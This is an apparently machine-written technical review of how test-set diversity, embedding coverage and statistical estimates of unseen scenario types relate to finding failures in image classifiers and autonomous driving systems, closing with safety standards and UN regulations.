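Engineers look for gaps in a test set because they assume that a set spread more widely across the embedding space will reveal more failures. The idea comes from ordinary software testing. According to *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025), similar test cases run the same parts of a program's source code and so reveal the same faults. A neural network processes cows and traffic cones with the same weights, so whether more varied inputs expose more faults has to be tested by experiment. Most of the experiments use small image classifiers. The training gains from mining rare examples don't show whether a more varied test set exposes more faults.

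### Grouping errors into faults

In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) used four public image collections: handwritten digits, clothes, everyday objects and house numbers. They trained five networks of different designs, four on one collection each and one on two, which gave six combinations with accuracies between 83% and 88%.

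Simply counting wrong answers would be misleading. If a network reads every slanted 7 as a 1, fifty slanted sevens produce fifty errors but reveal only one fault. The researchers therefore estimated the number of faults in four steps:

1. They collected every image that the network misclassified, from both the training and the test data.
2. VGG-16, an image network trained on a separate collection of millions of photographs, turned each of these images into 512 numbers. The researchers added the true class and the wrongly predicted class.
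3. Software compressed these vectors to fewer dimensions and clustered them with HDBSCAN, the method that Mütsch and colleagues use for traffic scenarios.
4. Each cluster counted as one fault. A test set revealed the fault if it contained at least one image from the cluster.

This gave between 85 and 187 faults per combination. To check that a cluster corresponds to a common cause, the researchers retrained two of the networks on 85% of the images in one cluster plus the original training data. The retrained networks correctly classified 67% and 69% of the cluster's remaining images on average, but only 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters. Before retraining, the networks had misclassified all of these images. So the clusters seem to group related errors, though imperfectly.

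HDBSCAN left 3% to 9% of the misclassified test images unassigned, and the researchers removed them. They considered this acceptable because frequent faults matter more. However, engineers searching for rare cases may want to find these isolated errors.

### Geometric diversity

The study's main measure of diversity is the determinant of a matrix of similarities. If each row of V is the feature vector of one test image, then

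G = det(V · Vᵀ)

The entry in row i and column j of V · Vᵀ is the dot product of images i and j. For two images with feature vectors a and b, the formula becomes

G = ‖a‖² · ‖b‖² − (a · b)²

If a = (1, 0) and b = (0.8, 0.6), both vectors have length 1 and their dot product is 0.8, so G = 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. If b is (0, 1) instead, the dot product is 0 and G = 1. If b equals a, G = 0. G is the square of the area of the parallelogram that the two vectors span. With more images, it is the square of the volume that their vectors span, and adding a near-copy of an image already in the set brings that volume close to zero.

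G depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions. Doubling b in the first case to (1.6, 1.2) raises G to 4 − 2.56 = 1.44, which is higher than for the two vectors at right angles. The researchers scaled every feature to between 0 and 1, but the images' vectors can still differ in length, so images with many strong features can raise the score.

G is also zero whenever a set has more images than there are numbers in each image's vector. With the 192-number embeddings of Mühlenstädt and Bause, any test set of more than 192 scenes would score zero. Engineers would have to score small batches or use longer vectors.

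Unlike the coverage measure C(r), geometric diversity needs no reference set, so a hundred bizarre scenes could score very high while covering almost none of ordinary traffic. The study therefore tests whether spread helps find faults, which is only part of the assumption behind a gap search.

### Diversity against coverage of activations

For each combination, the researchers drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. They calculated the rank correlation between each score and the number of faults in the set. With six combinations and five sizes, each score could have a statistically significant positive correlation in up to 30 cases.

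Seven of the scores measure coverage of the network's internal activations, meaning the outputs of its individual neurons. Unlike geometric diversity, they require access to the network or its training data.

| Score | What it measures | Significant positive correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | Volume spanned by the image features | 30 of 30 |
| Standard deviation | Spread of the image features around their mean | 10 of 30 |
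| K-multisection coverage | Share of the neurons' usual output ranges reached | 5 of 30 |
| Top-k coverage | Neurons that were among the most active in their layer | 4 of 30 |
| Likelihood-based surprise | Variety in how improbable the activations are, given the training data | 3 of 30 |
| Neuron coverage | Share of neurons activated | 2 of 30 |
| Boundary coverage | Outputs outside the range seen in training | 2 of 30 |
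| Strong activation coverage | Outputs above the range seen in training | 2 of 30 |
| Distance-based surprise | Variety in distance from the training activations | 0 of 30 |

The seven activation scores reached significance in 18 of 210 cases, where chance alone would produce about five. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, lists neuron coverage and surprise, two kinds of activation score, among the measures that researchers still use to judge the diversity of generated driving scenarios.

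Geometric diversity did much better, but its correlation with faults was modest, between 0.25 and 0.39 in four of the six combinations. A typical value of 0.31 means that diversity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the ranking by faults. The values are also surprisingly uniform. With 60 test sets, the standard error of such a correlation is about 0.12, so twenty estimates of a true value of 0.31 should range from roughly 0.1 to 0.5. An independent replication would help establish how strong the relation is.

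In preliminary experiments, neither diversity nor activation coverage correlated with the share of misclassified images. More diverse test sets contained more kinds of error but not more errors overall, and the finding about kinds depends on how the researchers counted them.

That method may be circular, because VGG-16 features determine both the diversity of a set and the clusters that count as faults. A set spread widely in this feature space might reach more clusters of any kind. To check this, Aghababaeyan and colleagues clustered all the test images, including the correctly classified ones, for two of the combinations, and compared the number of these clusters in a set with the number of faults. None of the eight correlations was positive and significant, which they took as evidence against the circularity.

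In the same check, the number of clusters of ordinary data that a test set reached didn't predict faults. This is discouraging for gap analysis, because engineers do something similar when they compare traffic datasets cluster by cluster.

All the sets in the main experiment were random samples, so the result doesn't show what happens when engineers deliberately choose a very diverse set. The same group later built a selection method around geometric diversity. *DeepGD* (2023) reports that the method chose more diverse sets than every competing method that also works without access to the network's internals, but the comparison used geometric diversity to measure how diverse the sets were.

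### Latent space class dispersion

Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Space Class Dispersion*, used the tested network's own embedding instead of one from a separate network. For each class, they calculated the centre of the training images' vectors and then the average distance of the test images of that class from it:

LSCD = (1/N) · Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) · Σⱼ d(cᵢ, sᵢⱼ)

Here N is the number of classes, cᵢ the centre of class i, nᵢ the number of test images in that class, and sᵢⱼ the vector of its j-th test image. A high value means the test images lie far from the typical training images of their class.

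The researchers tested this score on handwritten digits, house numbers and German traffic signs. They used the original test images and altered ones. To make the altered images, they added effects such as fog, rain or blur to correctly classified images and kept those that the network then got wrong. On the traffic signs, accuracy fell from 99.7% to about 1.5%, and dispersion rose from 55.7 to about 188.

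They also trained 129 deliberately faulty networks, called mutants, with 15 kinds of fault, such as wrong labels, missing training data or an unsuitable learning rate. A test set's mutation score is the share of its images on which a mutant's answer differs from the original network's, so a high score means the set makes the fault easy to notice.

Dispersion's correlation with the mutation score averaged 0.87 over the three collections, compared with 0.25 for distance-based surprise coverage. For traffic signs alone, dispersion's correlation was 0.98. Calculating dispersion for all the mutants took under three minutes, while a parallelised version of surprise coverage took about 100 minutes.

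But plain accuracy correlated even more strongly with the mutation score, at −0.95. This is expected, because the original network classified 99.7% of the ordinary traffic signs correctly. A mutant that disagrees with it on those images is almost always wrong, so the mutation score is nearly the same as the mutant's error rate.

The definition of dispersion also ties it closely to error. It is computed on vectors from the network's last layer, which has one number per class, and the network picks the class with the largest number. A misclassified image has its largest number under the wrong class, which tends to put its vector far from the centre of its true class. The altered images were in the test because the network had misclassified them.

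Calculating dispersion requires the true class of every test image, and anyone who has those labels can calculate accuracy directly. Vekariya and colleagues recommend dispersion as a substitute for training mutants because it takes less computation, and it may work for that. But dispersion is weak evidence that spreading a test set over unfamiliar regions reveals more faults when the tester doesn't know where the errors are.

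### Searching for likely failures instead

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing*, argue that testers should give up diversity as a goal. A classifier has one clear way to fail, which is to give the wrong answer, so they would first test the inputs most likely to cause one. One of their scores is the margin

max over j ≠ i of ( fⱼ(x) − fᵢ(x) )

where fᵢ is the network's output for the true class and fⱼ its output for any other. If a network gives a stop sign 5.0 for "stop" and 4.8 for "speed limit", the margin is −0.2. If the second value is 1.0, the margin is −4. The first image is the better candidate, because a slight change could tip the answer. On four image collections, such scores consistently revealed more errors than diversity measures did.

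However, Wang and colleagues count misclassified inputs, while Aghababaeyan and colleagues count clusters of errors. A search for likely errors can return the same fault many times. An engineer who wants to know whether a system fails at all should look for likely failures, while one who wants to find different weaknesses has some reason to look for variety as well.

### What carries over to driving

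An image classifier gives one answer per picture, which is right or wrong. In a driving system, a later module may correct an earlier one's mistake. For example, if the detector misses a car for a tenth of a second, the tracker can fill the gap so that the miss doesn't affect the driving.

Failures also develop over time. When a planner steers slightly too far left, the next scene and those after it differ from the recording. The embedding of a recorded scenario describes the original drive, but the failure may occur in traffic that arises only when the tested system is in control.

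Tests of complete driving systems provide suggestive evidence. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) compared five tools for picking tests likely to fail from 32,580 simulated road tests with known outcomes. On average, 80% of the tests chosen by the best tool failed, compared with 38% of those chosen at random. The sets hardly differed in diversity, but the organisers measured diversity by the average curvature of the roads, so a set of gentle bends can score the same as a mixture of straights and hairpins.

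*DRVN at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition* (2025) describes a tool that combines both aims. A network picks out the roads likely to cause a failure, and a second step selects the most varied of them. About 74% of the selected tests failed, but the tool selected only 14 per test suite on average, so it found about 10 failing tests per suite, against roughly 55 for the best tool. Variety should help reveal more distinct faults, but the organisers didn't count these for either tool.

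*Coverage-Guided Road Selection and Prioritization for Efficient Testing in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) removes redundant road tests and runs the difficult ones first. Its test order scores 0.9 on a measure that approaches 1 when failures come early, while random order scores 0.2. The comparison is doubtful because a random order should average at least 0.5.

More varied scenarios don't necessarily reveal more kinds of failure. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) compares three generators of collision scenarios. One of them, ChatScene, kept producing scenarios that differed from its earlier ones, but they led to few distinct kinds of collision. Different scenario descriptions often resulted in nearly the same driving behaviour in the simulator.

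Two projects come closer to using embeddings for test selection. *Foundation Models for Rapid Autonomy Validation* (2024), from the robotaxi company Zoox, groups similar scenarios in the embedding space of a network trained to reconstruct them. Its goal is to estimate how often and how severely a vehicle would collide, rather than to find as many kinds of failure as possible. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) sorts crash reports into 20 clusters and generates simulated tests from them. The clustering is based partly on embeddings of the reports' written accounts, not of traffic scenes.

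No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the number of distinct failures a planner or perception model has on driving scenarios selected by scene embeddings and on an equal number selected at random. The link between embedding coverage and failures is therefore untested for driving.

Engineers with a simulator could test this by running the driving system on several thousand scenarios, grouping the failures, drawing many test sets of equal size, and checking whether sets with higher coverage contain more of the groups. To avoid the circularity in the image study, the grouping should not use the encoder that measures coverage. *Dynasto* (2026) offers a suitable method. It describes each collision with 24 numbers, which give the relative positions and speeds of the two vehicles over the last eight time steps. It treats two collisions as duplicates if the distance between their descriptions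 is below a threshold, which was set using about 100 scenarios that people had sorted by hand.

### Failures in well-covered regions

Even if wider coverage reveals more failures, some will occur where the test set is already dense. Suppose a test set has 400 scenes of a car passing parked vehicles, and in a new scene the door of one parked car is opening. An encoder that receives only each road user's type, speed and position gives this scene the same embedding as one with the door closed. The new scene therefore falls in one of the densest regions of the set and counts as covered under every coverage measure, even though the driving system may hit the door.

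The relevant detail can also be in the input but have too little effect on the embedding. Suppose two cars drive at 20 m/s, the one in front brakes hard, and the one behind brakes equally hard half a second later. The second car travels 10 m farther before stopping, so an 11 m gap is enough but a 9 m gap leads to a collision. Because Zipfl's encoder learns to ignore random shifts of about this size, it tends to give the safe scene and the collision similar embeddings.

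Encoders can miss most of what matters for driving. Dimlioglu and colleagues told a vision-language model to describe each clip with a focus on the road users and the driving, then embedded the descriptions with a general language network. When they inspected the resulting clusters, they found no coherent driving characteristics, so they switched to counting characteristic words and word pairs.

Two recent sets of tests vary one detail at a time, which makes this kind of failure easier to find. *Fail2Drive* (2026) pairs routes in the CARLA simulator that have the same location and traffic but differ in one chosen feature. Seven recent driving models showed significant and consistent failures. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) generates families of scenarios that differ in a single measured factor. Engineers could compute embeddings for these scenarios. If a driving model passes one version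 and fails another, but the two embeddings are nearly identical, the encoder is unsuitable for judging coverage of that factor.

Nearby scenes do often carry similar risk. *DiCriTest* (2025) uses this to guide its search for critical scenarios. It divides the range of possible scenarios into small regions and calculates for each

K = F / D

where D stands for the tests in the region and F for the number that turned out critical. If K is close to 0 or 1, one or two tests represent the region well. If it lies in between, the number of tests matters. Suppose 3% of the scenes in a dense region cause a failure and the embedding gives no clue which ones. A single test has a 3% chance of finding one, 30 tests have a 60% chance, and it takes about 100 to reach 95%. A coverage measure that counts the region as covered after the first test would stop far too early.

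## How complete is the reference set?

Comparing two datasets reveals only situations that appear in at least one of them. If both come from the same collection of drives, and none of those drives passed a flooded underpass, coverage may still reach 100%. A better encoder or a stricter threshold doesn't help, because neither dataset contains a scene of a flooded underpass to embed.

*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of how several companies test automated vehicles, found that practitioners keep adding recorded and generated scenarios to their collections but lack a reliable way to tell whether those collections are comprehensive enough. Researchers have either checked recordings against a description of the ODD or used the frequency of known scenario types to estimate how much remains unseen.

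### Tags, moments and road users

*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) proposes four metrics. The metrics distinguish whether the collected scenarios cover the ODD from whether they cover everything in the recordings they came from.

Only the tag-based metric addresses the ODD. Engineers define scenario categories, such as a cut-in, and tags for relevant details, such as a truck nearby. If N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, and n is the number wanted for each combination, then

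Coverage_tag(n) = (1 / (n · |L| · |C|)) · Σ min(n, N(L, C))

where the sum runs over all combinations and |L| and |C| are the numbers of tags and categories. A combination with 500 scenarios counts no more than one with exactly n, so plentiful kinds can't compensate for scarce ones.

The time-based metric is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario. The actor-based metric is the share of relevant road users that play a main role in at least one scenario, where the relevant ones could be, for example, all those that come within 50 m. The actor-over-time metric also depends on when they play that role. A car that is nearby for 20 seconds and plays a main role for five of them counts fully in the actor-based metric but only as 25% in the actor-over-time metric.

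De Gelder and colleagues tested the metrics on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the ego vehicle, the one from whose viewpoint a scenario is described, and extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories.

| Metric | Result on highD |
|---|---|
| Tag-based, 18 tags | 100% for n = 10 |
| Time-based | About 75% |
| Actor-based | 100% for vehicles up to 10 m ahead in the same lane, less for every wider area |
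| Actor-over-time | Nearly the same for vehicles ahead in the same lane, mostly a little lower elsewhere |

The tag-based result doesn't measure coverage of weather, light or road layout, because the 18 tags describe only vehicle types, positions, relative speeds and manoeuvres. A collection with no wet roads could therefore score 100%. The average also hides combinations with few scenarios. According to the published counts, coverage for n = 100 is still 96.6%, although nine of the 180 combinations have fewer than 100 scenarios. One of them, in which the ego vehicle changes lanes in front of another vehicle while a third moves to the right, has only 12.

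The missing quarter in the time-based metric consists of moments that fit none of the ten categories. De Gelder and colleagues note that an eleventh category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would raise the result to 100%, though it would add no data. Even a single category as vague as "driving on a motorway" could also give 100%. Falsely detected scenarios raise the score too. A high score is therefore weak evidence of completeness, but a low one is useful because it points to moments and road users that the categories leave out. When all road users count as relevant, the 18 archetypes of Mühlenstädt and Bause reach only 62% on the actor-based metric, because the remaining road users matched no archetype.

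Improving one kind of coverage can also reduce the other. More categories capture more of the recordings, but some of the new categories will be rare, which lowers the tag-based score. De Gelder and colleagues leave the choice of adequate values to future work. They also note that a vehicle may encounter conditions outside its ODD, so even a reference set that covers the whole ODD may lack situations that occur in service.

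### Collecting until no new cluster appears

Clusters could replace the hand-made categories. Kerber, Wagner and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Clustering of the Scenario Space for the Assessment of Automated Driving*, using a hand-defined distance rather than a learned one. They extracted 46,681 scenarios from highD, each with at least one lane change. For every moment, they divided the space around the ego vehicle into eight slots: ahead and behind in three lanes, and directly beside it on the left and right.

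If both scenarios have a vehicle in a slot, the slot adds the difference between the two vehicles' positions, divided by 95 m, to the distance between the scenarios. If only one has a vehicle there, the slot adds 1.5, and if neither does, it adds nothing. For example, if the car ahead is 20 m away in one scenario and 39 m away in the other, and only one scenario has a truck on the right, the distance is 0.2 + 1.5 = 1.7. The software averages these distances over the scenario.

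This distance is easy to explain to an inspector, unlike a learned embedding. But as Kerber and colleagues acknowledge, it ignores the ego vehicle's own movement, so a queue at 30 km/h and one at 120 km/h count as identical if the gaps are the same.

The researchers then merged similar scenarios step by step and chose the stopping point by hand, lowering the threshold until the clusters looked uniform. They compared only scenarios from the same location with the same number of vehicles. With three vehicles, the average cluster held 1.89% of the scenarios, and with five it held 0.72%. That corresponds to about 53 and 139 clusters, so the collection becomes harder to complete with each additional vehicle.

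Kerber and colleagues proposed a coverage criterion but did not test it. Data collection at a location begins with a discovery phase, in which new clusters appear. In the expansion phase, variations widen the existing clusters. In the convergence phase, no new clusters appear, and the existing ones become denser without widening. Collection ends when the density passes a threshold. They would repeat this for each kind of location and use smaller samples to check similar roads, because they don't think a result from one road holds for all.

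A coarse merging threshold causes early convergence because broad clusters absorb almost any scene. A long stretch without new clusters may just mean that the remaining scene types are rare.

### Estimating the unseen share

The number of types seen exactly once gives an estimate of how much remains unseen. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed this method while working on the Enigma cipher. If f₁ is the number of types that occur once among n scenes, then

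P(next scene is of an unseen type) ≈ f₁ / n

If 120 of 10,000 scenes are the only examples of their types, the estimate is 120 / 10,000 = 1.2%. This is the chance that a scene removed at random has a type that doesn't occur among the other 9,999. A scene that the fleet records tomorrow has about the same chance of being a type not in the collection. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the systematic error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of scenes, so it is negligible for large collections.

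The 1.2% is a total for all unseen types and doesn't show how many there are or how rare each one is, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) emphasises. It could consist of 120 types that each make up one in 10,000 scenes, or of about 12,000 types that each make up one in a million. Another 10,000 scenes would reveal about 76 of the 120 types in the first case, but only about 120 of the 12,000 in the second.

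The number of types seen exactly twice, f₂, helps to tell the cases apart. In 1984 the statistician Anne Chao published a lower bound on the number of unseen types, f₁² / (2 · f₂). With 60 types seen twice, the bound is 120. If almost no type occurs twice, the bound rises into the thousands, and engineers can expect to keep finding new types for a long time.

A gap can also be a type that is present but too rare. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore extend the idea to all types with fewer than τ examples:

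B(τ) = Σ P(x), over all types x with fewer than τ examples

For τ = 1, this is the share of probability in unseen types. The tests of the measure used data from wearable sensors and hospital records, not driving data. In both, about 95% of the probability lay in types with fewer than five examples when the types were defined finely. But the calculation uses observed frequencies as probabilities, which assigns zero to every unseen type. The 95% therefore comes entirely from types seen one to four times, and the true figure may be higher.

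### How many scenes until every type has appeared?

The coupon-collector problem approaches the question from the other side. It takes its name from collectors who buy packets with random pictures until they have the full set. If 100 types are equally likely, the first scene always shows a new one. When only one type is still missing, finding it takes 100 further scenes on average. The expected total is

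100 · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) ≈ 519

Some types of traffic scene are much rarer than others, and the rarest type determines how many scenes a complete reference set needs. The chance that a type with probability p appears at least once in n scenes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% gives n ≈ 3/p, so a type that makes up one in a million scenes requires about three million scenes. A car that supplied one independent scene per minute would have to drive nonstop for almost six years to collect them.

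Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, turned this into a rule for ending data collection:

1. Engineers count how often each known scenario type occurs.
2. They add an imaginary type with an assumed probability p_new and scale the other probabilities down to make room for it.
3. A simulation draws scenarios at random until every type, including the imaginary one, has appeared. It repeats this many times.
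4. The number of draws by which 95% of the repetitions were complete is the required size, S.
5. If the dataset has more than S scenarios and no new type has turned up, engineers conclude that no type at least as common as p_new is missing.

The conclusion in the last step is slightly too strong. The calculation shows that a missing type would probably have appeared by now if it existed, not that there is a 95% probability that it doesn't exist.

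Hauer and colleagues mostly used invented frequencies. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied the rule to learned clusters. Their encoder compresses three seconds of highD traffic into 64 numbers and assigns them to the nearest entry in a catalogue of typical scenarios, which it learns at the same time. They trained it on 9,841 scenarios with three catalogue sizes. The table shows how many scenarios each calculation requires at 95%. The second column is calculated from the formula above for the imaginary type alone.

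| p_new | Imaginary type alone | Hauer, motorway, 15 types | Hauer, city, 30 types | Roßberg, 64 types | Roßberg, 128 types | Roßberg, 253 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 2,991 | 46,007 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 29,966 | 47,876 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 0.00001 | 299,572 | 332,544 | 299,600 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

The figure of 332,544 is probably a calculation error, because the other 14 or 15 motorway types are far too common to add anything to the 299,572.

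Hauer and colleagues concluded that the number of known types hardly matters, and Roßberg and colleagues see their results as contradicting this. The two sets of figures agree, however, if the rarest known type determines how many scenarios are needed. Half of the 30 city types have probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.0005, so they take longer to find than an imaginary type with a probability of 0.001. A larger catalogue also requires more scenarios because it splits common types into rare ones. A type with a single member among the 9,841 scenarios would require about 29,500 scenarios on its own, close to the result for 128 types. In the bottom row, the imaginary type is rarer than all the others, and the catalogue size makes almost no difference.

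The rule also applies to only one missing type. If 12,000 types each make up one in a million scenes, a sample of three million scenes would lack about 600 of them. A 95% chance of including them all would require about 12.4 million scenes.

### Independent scenes and the size of clusters

Both estimates assume that each scene is an independent draw from the traffic the vehicle will meet. Recordings violate this in several ways, one of which is that frames from the same event are not independent. Suppose the 10,000 scenes come from 1,000 events with ten frames each, and 120 types occur in exactly one event. Each of these types then appears ten times in the data, so no type appears exactly once and the Good-Turing estimate is zero. Counting events instead of frames gives an estimate of 120 / 1,000 = 12%.

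Location causes a similar error that is harder to correct. Hauer and colleagues warn that more data from the flatlands is unlikely to reveal scenarios that are typical of mountains. If a fleet drives only certain routes, a small unseen share means only that its data cover those routes well. Selective recording triggers also distort the estimates, because they change how often each scenario type appears. Roßberg and colleagues balanced their data so that lane keeping, left lane changes and right lane changes were about equally common. As a result, the frequencies in their calculation differ from those in real motorway traffic.

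Engineers can measure the effect of location by holding out one city. With the six cities of Argoverse 2, they could define types on five, estimate the unseen share there, and then measure the share of events in the sixth that belong to no known type. If the estimate is 1% and the measured share is 5%, the estimate doesn't carry over to new cities. The gap could be even larger for a country that drives on the other side of the road.

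The size of the clusters can change the result even more. The estimated unseen share is 100% if engineers treat every scene as its own type, because every type then occurs once, and zero if they merge all scenes into one type. A clustering method can also fix the estimate in advance. HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 25 never produces a cluster with one member, so the estimate is zero if engineers ignore the scenarios it leaves unassigned. If they count each unassigned scenario as its own type, the estimate equals the unassigned share. For Mütsch and colleagues, that share was 71.4% or 36.9%, depending on the minimum cluster size.

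Pal and colleagues show the same effect on sensor data, where adding device tilt and movement intensity to the type definition raised the number of types from 14 to 78. They point out that merging types can only make coverage look better. Roßberg and colleagues looked for a way to choose the right number of types but found none. Going from 64 to 253 types reduced the error in reconstructing unseen scenarios from 4.40 to 2.70, but accuracy in predicting the next manoeuvre stayed between 85% and 90% for all catalogue sizes.

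A fixed catalogue is also poorly suited to finding new scenario types. The encoder assigns every scenario to the nearest entry, so an unfamiliar one is counted as an existing type. Its distance to that entry would reveal it, but only if the encoder represents what is unfamiliar about it. Engineers should therefore report an unseen share only together with the encoder and the rule for forming types, and preferably for several cluster sizes.

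### Weighing a gap by exposure and severity

An unseen share of 1.2% would be harmless if it consisted of unusual parking manoeuvres and alarming if it consisted of people lying on the road. Zhang and colleagues take their definition of risk from the functional safety standard ISO 26262, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Pal and colleagues build this into their measure by giving each type a weight w(x):

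B*(τ) = Σ P(x) · w(x), over all types x with fewer than τ examples

P(x) is the exposure, or how often the vehicle will encounter the type. Suppose cars creeping out of a parking space make up one in 1,000 scenes, the system hits one in 10,000 of them, and the severity is 1. An overturned lorry across a dark motorway occurs in one in a million scenes, the system hits one in 20, and the severity is 1,000. The first gap contributes 0.0000001 and the second 0.00005, or 500 times as much, although the lorry scene is a thousand times rarer. For a shuttle that never leaves the city, the exposure to the lorry is zero, so the first gap contributes more. The exposure must therefore be estimated from the roads where the vehicle will drive, which may differ from those in the reference set.

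Weights are hard to set. Simulated criticality like Zipfl's can give rough weights for known clusters, but types that no one has recorded have none. Developers can still use severity to decide how long to keep looking. Hauer and colleagues admit that p_new is difficult to choose, and one way is to start from the harm a developer will accept. If a developer accepts one fatal crash from unknown situations per 100 million scenes, and the system would crash fatally in a tenth of the scenes of an unseen type, that type can make up at most one in 10 million scenes. Ruling out a more common type with 95% confidence takes about 30 million independent scenes without a new type. Collections of ordinary driving are rarely this large, so developers also need sources that concentrate on harm, such as crash records.

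### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO 21448 is the standard that comes closest to addressing unseen situations. It covers hazards that arise when no component has failed, a topic known as the safety of the intended functionality. Zhang and colleagues attribute these hazards to specifications that omit a condition, such as a damaged traffic sign, and to functions that perform too poorly, such as a detector that misses the car ahead in glare. Developers following the standard should reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios, and they have to justify their own validation targets.

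ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, extends safety work to the datasets used for training and testing. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. UL 4600 leaves the choice of methods largely to the developer.

Regulators have moved in the same direction. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two instruments, a Global Technical Regulation and UN Regulation No. 185 (AUTOCRYPT, *The UN GTR for ADS*). UN News (2026) expected entry into force in about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January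 2027. The dates may refer to different instruments. In the European Union, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 already governs approval of fully automated vehicles in four use cases.

The UN rules require manufacturers to run a safety management system, validate the vehicle in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads, and document a safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). De Gelder and colleagues describe an earlier UN framework with several such forms of testing, which requires the test scenarios to cover the ODD adequately but leaves open what counts as adequate. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the safety case and monitoring in service, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise contrasts the draft's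 safety case with a single performance threshold. A minimum coverage percentage would fit poorly into such rules.

Monitoring vehicles in service can reveal situations missing from both the assessed set and the reference set, but only after a vehicle has encountered them on a public road.

No standards body or authority appears to have stated publicly whether it accepts scene embeddings as evidence of coverage. A manufacturer could include them in a safety case but would have to persuade the assessor. De Gelder and colleagues argue that assessment results should be unambiguous and that authorities and the public should be able to understand them. Hauer and colleagues expect certification authorities to find automatically formed clusters harder to interpret than familiar driving situations, even if the clusters are no less suitable for testing. A manufacturer would therefore do better to present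 each gap as a set of recorded scenes with a description, the estimated exposure and the tests that followed, and to use the embedding distance only to explain how the engineers found the gap.
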